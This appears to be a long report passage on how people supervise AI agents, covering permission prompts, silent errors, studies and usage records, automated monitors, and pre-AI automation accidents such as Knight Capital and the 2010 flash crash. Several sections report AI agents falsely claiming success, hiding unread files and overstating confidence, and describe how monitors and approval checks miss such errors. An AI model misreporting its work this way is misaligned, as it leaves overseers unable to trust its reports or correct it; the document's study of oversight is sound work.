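*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. Some of this may be sensible, since not every action needs scrutiny. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were also more careful about destructive commands.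 *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people and found that few noticed when an attacker had compromised their agent. Technical professionals did no better than the rest.

The closest evidence on experts comes from medicine. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that a screening image stays in view until the specialist chooses to move on, which makes it similar to a permission prompt. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases were positive. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the same cancers in daily work, where cancer is rare, than in the separate session, even though real patients depended on their daily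 work.

A command that deletes a database is easier to see than a faint tumor, so engineers may miss dangerous prompts much less often. A company could find out with a similar experiment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the user catches them. For permission prompts, the company could show its engineers a harmless imitation of a dangerous command every month or two. Showing imitations more often and giving feedback might make the engineers more vigilant, as it did in the visual-search experiments, but the results would then be weak evidence of how they review prompts when real danger is rare.

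## Experiments on agent errors that raise no alarm

A permission prompt at least shows the user the action, but management by exception shows her only the actions that set off a signal. It therefore also requires that someone has defined what counts as abnormal, that the system can detect it, and that the signal arrives before the harm becomes permanent. Taylor's assistants could meet the first two conditions, but software often can't when an agent makes a silent error.

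### From a wrong name to a report of success

Suppose a manager asks an agent to disable the account of J. Lee, a contractor whose contract ends today. Two people at the company have that name. The agent searches the staff directory, takes the first result, account 4471, and sends a request to disable it. The directory service checks that the request is correctly formed, that the agent has permission and that the account exists. It then disables the account and returns "success". To verify its work, the agent looks up account 4471 and finds it disabled. It reports: "I've disabled J. Lee's account and confirmed the change."

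Account 4471 belongs to an employee in payroll. She discovers on Monday that she can't log in, and the contractor keeps his access all weekend. The company may have alarms for failed requests, or for more than 20 accounts disabled in an hour, but one successful request to disable an ordinary account would trigger neither. The agent's own check missed the error because it used the same wrong account number.

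A rule that halts any request where two people match the name could have caught this mistake. But someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand, and the next mistake will probably be different.

Sometimes the agent does detect the problem, but too late for its warning to help. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were supposed to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agents canceled first, found that no suitable seat was available, and only then told the user, who no longer had a flight.

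### Norman's case for better feedback

Autopilots had a similar problem decades ago. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that accidents blamed on too much automation were the fault of automatic equipment that gave its operators too little feedback.

In 1985, an outer engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further. By then the crew had too little time to work out the cause, and the plane fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had instead handed the controls to the first officer. The captain still wouldn't have been flying the plane himself, but the first officer would probably have mentioned that he was having to correct more and more.

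Norman describes a 1979 crash on Cape Cod to show that automation wasn't essential to the problem. The captain became incapacitated during the landing, and the first officer didn't realize it because this captain hardly ever answered him anyway. When United Airlines had captains fake subtle incapacitation in a simulator, the other crew member took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognize it and correct the situation, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Similarly, if an agent normally works in silence for ten minutes, its user can't tell from the silence that it has misunderstood the task.

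Norman considered the overuse of alarms a good example of how not to inform people. Each instrument had its own threshold, and the resulting alarms were numerous and unreliable. If an agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day and an alarm wrongly flags 1 percent of them, its supervisor gets 20 false alarms a day. If the agent makes one serious mistake in a five-day week, she gets about 100 false alarms for each real one. She may stop reading them, much as staff at the trading firm Knight Capital failed to act on automated emails before its losses in 2012.

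Displaying the information isn't enough either. In another of Norman's cases, a plane was leaking fuel from one wing, and the autopilot kept it level by turning the control wheel. All three crew members could see the wheel, but nobody noticed it had turned until the second officer had spotted an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal simulator re-creation, the second officer again missed the wheel's movement, even though he had read the accident report.

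Norman wanted automation to comment on its work continually but without nagging, as a good crew member does, and he admitted that nobody knew how to build this. Language models can now produce such commentary, but it helps only if people look in the right place and the agent's account is true.

### What people check when nothing looks wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how people supervise an agent with and without a visible sign of failure. The study began with interviews of 12 regular AI users, some of whom were in effect already managing by exception. One looked at little of the agent's work "unless it is not working". Another checked the work at first and stopped once it seemed good. Norman had warned in an essay that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because its supervisors become complacent.

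In the experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each had a coding agent write six short functions:

- **Correct output:** two functions met all the requirements.
- **Silent defect:** two broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks supplied with the task.
- **Visible failure:** two failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong.

Participants needed a pass before they could move on, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

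Participants easily identified the visible failures. Of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, they fixed 28 and left the other 43 in the code they handed in. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the required checks, but often in ways that couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, a billing function was supposed to subtract refunds but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero.

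Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases. They recognized the defect in 30 of these and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more defects in other ways. Participants therefore failed most often at the first step, producing the evidence.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Even the shorter average is far longer than the 30-second veto window in the drone experiment, and nobody had warned these reviewers where to look.

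Confidence was a poor guide to whether someone had missed a defect. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 for caught defects and 3.49 for missed ones. Asking users what they tested may therefore reveal more than asking "Are you sure?" Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

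A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after one, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The overall catch rate depends on which defects the researchers chose, since people fixed 8 percent of the defects in one task and 75 percent in another. The tasks were also short, and one participant said they didn't feel important enough to deserve much effort. But a third of the outputs contained silent defects, and participants saw their first-round results before starting the second. Their success rate rose from 28 to 51 percent between rounds, but ordinary users rarely get such clear notice that passing code can be wrong.

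### A clearer record of the agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether people find more silent errors when the agent's log is easier to read. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows a web-browsing agent's plan, actions and screenshots.

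In the first study, participants used the existing interface. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

The second study tested three summaries of a finished task. People recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative. Participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did badly because people often accepted a wrong answer when the process looked reasonable. The steps in the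 J. Lee example (search, disable, confirm) would look reasonable too.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant log entries and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Standard display | New display |
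|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display seems to have made people faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors, though with 12 participants even the difference in speed could be due to chance.

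Some of the misplaced confidence may come from the annotations, which the researchers wrote by hand but based on the agent's own log. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display put a green check mark beside it. Automatically generated annotations would probably have the same weakness unless they drew on another source of information.

### The agent as the alarm

Norman's first officer would have spoken up when something seemed odd. An agent can do this by asking a question, stating low confidence or reporting at the end that the job is incomplete. In tests from 2026, all three signals were unreliable.

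**Asking for help.** Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five pieces of necessary information in each of 300 tasks. The agent could get them back by asking a simulated human the right questions. These are the results for database queries, where a task counts as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts:

| Model | Gaps it asked about | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask |
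|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 90.7% | 39.3% |

On software engineering tasks, no model asked about more than 36.2 percent of the gaps, and the best model solved 9.4 percent of the tasks. The scoring is strict, since an agent that asks about four gaps out of five still fails. Newer models may do better. Trinh and colleagues also showed that training a smaller model to ask good questions improved both its questions and its success rate.

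In one of their side experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database task but not explore the data, and it asked about only 11 percent of the gaps. Most gaps became apparent only during the work, when the agent may already be making changes. This matters for anyone who wants an agent to ask all its questions before it starts.

An agent that asked about everything would be useless as an alarm, so Liu and colleagues tested whether agents both act and hold back when they should. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one version of each task, but a single changed detail in the other means it should refuse or ask. A pair counted only if the agent handled both versions correctly, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best of 17 models scored 59.5 percent, and 13 scored below 50 percent.

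In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success. Some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted a 77 percent chance. If a company had a person review only the tasks where an agent's stated confidence was below 70 percent, an agent that always answered 77 percent would never trigger a review, despite failing 78 percent of the time.

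Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made after it, though the differences weren't always significant. Telling the agent to look for bugs produced the best-calibrated estimates. A user may therefore learn more by asking what is wrong with the work than by asking whether it succeeded.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In one example, an airline agent said it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of one. Agents falsely claimed success at the end of 45 percent of the failed airline conversations and 47 percent of the failed retail ones, or about one in ten of all conversations in those two areas.

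In telecom, the figure was only 3 percent of failures. The simulated customer there could independently check whether the agent's actions had worked, which may have discouraged or exposed false claims. The tasks also differed in other ways, so Advani doesn't treat the comparison as proof.

A second language model, asked to review the conversation, was poor at telling false successes from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no combination of five models and five sets of instructions scored above 0.65. The reviewing models tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the task. A much simpler program, trained on word patterns in conversations with known outcomes, scored 0.83.

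Newer models also often fail to disclose incomplete work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on reviewing collections of files. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In those runs, the agent falsely claimed the review was complete 52.8 percent of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5 percent of the time, and disclosed it less than 20 percent of the time.

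Agents that made these false claims missed 58.2 percent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so these rates don't apply to all agent work. The tools worked and the files fit within the models' limits, so an alarm for technical faults would not have gone off.

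In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated 23 kinds of agent failure. They tended to expect the more severe kinds to be harder to notice (the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). The users were rating short scenarios, and they may have judged some failures severe because they were hidden. Mittal and colleagues also collected 6,623 accounts of failures from Reddit, of which 10.3 percent involved agents misreporting their own actions. These accounts exclude false reports that users never discovered.

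### Checks that don't wait for a signal

Management by exception can catch an error that breaks a rule written in advance, such as a payment above a limit or an attempt to use a forbidden tool. It can also catch a failed command, or a mismatch between two records that a program compares.

Management by exception can't be relied on when the agent satisfies every rule and is still wrong. Examples include disabling the wrong J. Lee's account, guessing a missing price and skipping a file. To catch such errors, somebody has to schedule checks that run whether or not anyone, including the agent, suspects a mistake, and that use information other than the agent's own report. For J. Lee, a program could compare account 4471 with the personnel department's list of contracts ending today. For a file review, it could count the files the agent opened, much as Smyth and colleagues did.

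Published designs describe recording actions much more often than checking them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, checkpoint placement in 6, and a validator independent of the agent in 4. Companies may have controls they don't publish, so these counts don't show how common such checks are in practice.

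Where no program can make the comparison, a person can check a random sample. Suppose an agent finishes 200 tasks a week and falsely reports success on 20 of them. A supervisor who checks 20 tasks at random can expect to find about two of the false reports and has roughly a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. Even one shows her that the agent's reports are unreliable, and she can then check the rest if the work is reversible. For irreversible actions, a sample taken afterwards comes too late, so the independent check has to cover every such action before it runs.

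## Usage records from deployed agents

Usage records cover people doing their own work, on code and data they care about, with no mistakes planted by researchers. Most of these records come from companies that sell agents. The records contain clicks and times, which are only indirect evidence of attention.

### How long agents work without a person

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, drew on two sources. Anthropic could follow whole sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code. For agents that customers had built on its models, it could analyze only individual tool calls. These figures come from Claude Code, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent:

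| Measure | Result | How Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a turn | Median about 45 seconds; 99.9th percentile over 45 minutes | Time from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts |
| Full automatic approval | About 20% of sessions for newer users, over 40% by a user's 750th session | Share of sessions with no manual approval, grouped by the user's experience |
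| Interruptions | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent |
| Questions from the agent | More frequent than interruptions, with the gap growing on complex tasks | Stops by agent and user in 500,000 sessions, grouped by task complexity |

Turns were even shorter in independent logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds. A developer who needs 20 seconds to respond, as in the earlier worked example, would be too late to stop anything in about half of those turns.

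Users make most corrections after the agent has acted. They interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of prompts they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent acts first and reports afterwards, as at level 7 of Sheridan's scale, which suits code under version control.

Very long turns are rare, and people seem to be less involved in them. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of Claude Code records by the software-analytics company Jellyfish Research, classed supervision as low when a person was active for 30% or less of a turn. That applied to 9% of ordinary turns and 83% of the longest. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since two minutes of typing is half of a four-minute turn but about 2% of a 94-minute one. Agents also aren't always working during long turns, and one ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process.

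### Several agents at once

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how many tasks each user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran at once during one week in June. They counted tasks as simultaneous if they were in separate threads and overlapped for at least 30 seconds. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two tasks at once, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's own staff. Among staff, 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point that week.

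Five agents is more than the four that seemed a sensible limit in the fan-out example, though a weekly peak may last only a minute and some agents need little attention. These explanations account less well for the heaviest users. Staff at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day. To watch all of it in 12 hours without a break, a person would have to follow six agents at once, so much of that work probably runs unwatched. Interviews by Salerno and colleagues suggest that seeing an agent's reasoning helps only when users can keep up with it.

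### Approvals, plans and settings

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, asked permission before 15.8% of tool calls in a one-week sample of command-line sessions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests (Giri and Raina, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, 2026). Kiro users therefore refused about one in 220 of all tool calls.

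A high approval rate may reflect harmless requests rather than careless review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's internal agents. Of these, 720 would have required a person's approval, and an automatic reviewer allowed 713 (99%). By that reviewer's standard, someone who approved 97% would be refusing too many. The reviewer can be wrong, and OpenAI's staff aren't typical users, but a careful person could plausibly approve 97% of prompts. The study of 1,053 testers is stronger evidence of inattention because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

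Claude Code users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they still read some of what it shows them. A plan comes before the work and concerns what users want, which they know better than whether a particular shell command is safe. But they may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts switched off, as did 13.4% of the Kiro sessions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can.

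Later records will be hard to compare with these. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists the company's automatic check as the built-in default for recent versions of Claude Code. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that only about 7% of chats in a similar mode of the code editor Cursor interrupt the user. If an automatic check handles the routine requests, the remaining prompts will be more unusual, and people might refuse a larger share of them without having become more careful.

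### Active monitoring or inattention?

Anthropic has published both main interpretations of its records. In February, it took the rises in automatic approval and interruptions together as a sign that experienced users were actively monitoring the agent, letting it run and stepping in when needed. In August, it wrote that the approval rate suggested many users were "clicking through reflexively". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that in more than 90% of turns, even experienced users don't intervene.

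Interruptions could rise without anyone watching more closely. A user who approves each action by hand can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but with automatic approval she has to interrupt it. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% when approving automatically. Moving from 20% to 40% automatic approval would then raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%, which matches the reported rise. A gap that wide is unlikely, so the move to automatic approval probably explains only part of the rise.

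The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic's chart of automatic approval covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

Anthropic listed five reasons for interrupting an agent. The most common were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action wasn't on the list. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. When asked why they intervened, 65% chose a misunderstood task or wrong direction, and 34% chose a risky or destructive command.

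Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review. Wu and colleagues found no link between greater autonomy and the use of other safeguards, so these developers did not seem to compensate elsewhere. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

Users seem to keep judging the results. In Baumann and colleagues' logs, people objected about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code as when they wrote it themselves. Yet a scanner found about 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in the agent-written commits and 0.12 in the human-written ones, though the projects may have differed in other ways. Security flaws are often silent errors, which users may not notice.

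Experienced users probably monitor whether the agent's work is going in the right direction, but there is much less evidence that they watch for a rare command that could do permanent damage.

Researchers could separate the two interpretations only if they knew how many turns called for an interruption. For example, a beginner who interrupts 5% of turns when 6% need it may fail to interrupt as few as 1% of turns that need it, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% when 30% need it misses at least 21%, despite interrupting more often. Researchers could identify the turns that need interruption through an independent check, or they could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions.

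They could then follow the same users before and after those users turn on automatic approval. If users are monitoring actively, they should stop at least as large a share of bad turns as before, and most stops should come soon after the first visible sign of trouble. If users are no longer watching, that share should fall, and more stops should come after the damage. It would also help to record whether the agent's log was on the screen and how long users spent on each prompt.

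Records of how often the agent asks questions also conflict. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, while Anthropic found that it asked more often than users interrupted it. Differences in the users and, in part, the periods covered by the logs may explain the disagreement. Neither count measures whether the agent asked at the right moments, and tests of agents' confidence give reason to doubt that it did.

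### What 0.8% irreversible means

For its February study, Anthropic also randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. Claude judged each call from its context and classed 0.8% as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

At that rate, about 8,000 of every million calls would be irreversible, or one in 125. An agent making five calls a second would make an irreversible call every 25 seconds on average. If irreversible calls were spread randomly, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. In practice they probably cluster, because an agent that sends invoices makes many of them while one that only reads code makes none.

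The share of irreversible calls doesn't show how much harm they do, because it counts a reminder email and the deletion of a company's only customer database equally. Suppose 1% of the 8,000 irreversible calls are mistakes. If each of the 80 mistakes costs $5, the total is $400. If one of them instead deletes a database worth $1 million, the total is just over $1 million, but the share is still 0.8%.

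A call that runs a script making 10,000 changes also counts as only one call. Reversible calls can do harm too. The company can restore the payroll employee's account, but that won't undo the access the contractor had over the weekend.

The estimate is uncertain because Claude often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, and it may not have known whether a deleted file had a backup. If Claude wrongly classed just 0.5% of the reversible calls as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 calls classed as irreversible would be errors. Sampling by call also gives more weight to long tasks with many routine steps, so the share of *tasks* with an irreversible step could be much higher.

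Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, but described such estimates as upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The estimate was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were less involved in the work that was probably hardest to check afterwards.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's August announcement also compared harm under manual approval and under its automatic check. The company studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if its severity score was at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3%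 of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The rate was also lower with the automatic check at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The automatic check may not have caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. Cautious developers may have kept manual approval for work on live systems, where a mistake is more likely to be severe. That would make manual approval look worse even if it protected people equally well.

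Differences in flagging alone could also create a gap. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 24 of which contain serious harm. If the safety system flags 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in automatic mode, although the two modes are equally safe. The system might flag more automatic sessions if, for example, it also picks up attempts that the check blocked. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. A randomized comparison would assign the mode by chance and count harm across all sessions, flagged or not.

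### How soon companies find out

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its own staff use, but the results come too late for a veto. IT Brief UK reports that a language model reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends and sends suspicious cases to people. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of a two-hour session, the review might not flag it for almost two and a half hours.

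Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, writes that OpenAI's monitor flagged every case employees had reported, along with others they hadn't. OpenAI can't yet say with confidence how many cases the monitor misses. A warning after half an hour may still be soon enough to restore a file, cancel a leaked password or spot a problem that builds up over several sessions. OpenAI plans to have the monitor check high-risk actions before they run, particularly those where a single step could do irreversible harm.

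## Case reports from fast automation before AI agents

A monitor that reports half an hour later, like OpenAI's, can't prevent damage that happens within minutes. Stock traders, missile crews and pilots had this problem with much simpler software than language models. Their accidents were deadly or expensive enough that official investigators reconstructed them, sometimes to the second.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

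Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the morning's events in a legal order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

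The mistake was in Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight was adding code for a new trading program, and that code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when a customer's order was filled, and didn't retest the function.

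In late July 2012, a technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work. On August 1, orders with the reused setting reached that server and started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Someone who took 30 seconds to stop it would have let through about 44,000 trades, but would still have prevented most of the damage. At the average rate of loss, those trades would have cost Knight about $5 million, less than it had lost in a software accident the previous October.

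Knight also had earlier warnings. From about 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, but the account mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Their main risk screen didn't show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Another part of the system had recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but the router never received that information.

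Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they tried undoing the latest change, a reasonable first guess, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. The user of a misbehaving agent faces a similar choice between stopping it at once and trying to correct it while it runs.

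### Limits that don't need a diagnosis

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls designed to systematically prevent orders such as those that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, those with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates. Knight relied partly on people watching the risk screen. The SEC found this inadequate because the screen couldn't stop an order.

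Knight's figures show why a block on trading had to be automatic. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which would have passed the limit in less than a second if they had built up evenly. No person could respond that quickly, but a program could have blocked further orders even if no one knew that Power Peg existed.

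An automatic limit catches only what somebody has decided to count, so it wouldn't have protected the wrong J. Lee's account.

The rule had also been in force for about a year without protecting Knight. In its first compliance review, the firm mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

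### A five-second pause in the flash crash

On May 6, 2010, US share indexes that were already down fell another 5 to 6 percent in minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash together and reported their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume,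 so the program sold faster even as the price fell.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the rally by giving participants time to enter, change or cancel orders.

Five seconds is hardly enough time for a person to understand a market crash and decide what to do. The pause probably worked mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another while new orders arrived. CME Group was describing its own safeguard, and we can't test whether the price would have turned without it. But the recovery came so soon after the pause that coincidence seems unlikely.

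Pauses by individual firms, by contrast, made things worse for anyone who still had to sell. Many firms' trading programs had stopped automatically when prices moved sharply, and their staff then had to judge whether it was safe to resume. Stopping protected each firm but left few buyers for individual shares, some of which traded for a penny.

The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 percent away from where the shares had been trading moments before. CME Group wanted the exchanges to set the standards for such cancellations in advance.

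Regulators also introduced longer pauses. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. People can make some use of a pause that long. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* lists similar rules for share-index futures, including a two-minute pause if a contract moves more than 3.5 percent within an hour during overnight trading.

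### Price swings that end before anyone can react

Other price swings end before a person can respond. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argue that the speed of trading had produced a new kind of market behavior in which people could no longer intervene in real time. An earlier version of the paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports 18,520 crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011, or at least 12 per trading day, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. To be counted, a share's price had to rise or fall by at least 0.8 percent without interruption, according to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*.

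The change in behavior appeared in crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than 950 milliseconds. Johnson and colleagues note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that she is in trouble. They suggest that very fast programs have only a few strategies, so many of them do the same thing at once and push the price sharply in one direction.

That explanation is disputed. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found that a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60 percent of the events they studied. One large order can move a price sharply without any feedback between programs. Fewer than 40 percent of the prices recovered completely within the next 100 trades. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) still describes the causes as controversial.

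Whatever the cause, the veto window for such an event is too short for a person to use, so only a limit set beforehand could act during it. Not every event needs a veto, since most affect only one company's shares and are much milder than the 2010 crash. They are also so common that many traders have stopped tracking them.

### Patriot crews and misidentified aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a Patriot missile killed the two crew members of a British Tornado. Ten days later, another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

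Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, attribute the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft to misclassified tracks, or radar objects that the system misidentified. Against ballistic missiles, crews monitored the system in a fully automatic mode, and it engaged them successfully in both Gulf wars. If the screen labels an aircraft as a missile, an operator has only the 10 to 15 seconds of the veto window to find other information showing that a veto is necessary.

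According to the British military inquiry, the Patriot system misidentified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew launched in self-defense. The crew had about a minute to decide, so this case was closer to management by consent than to a veto. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed, so the Tornado's crew might have survived if the Patriot crew had waited. But if the threat had been real, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew.

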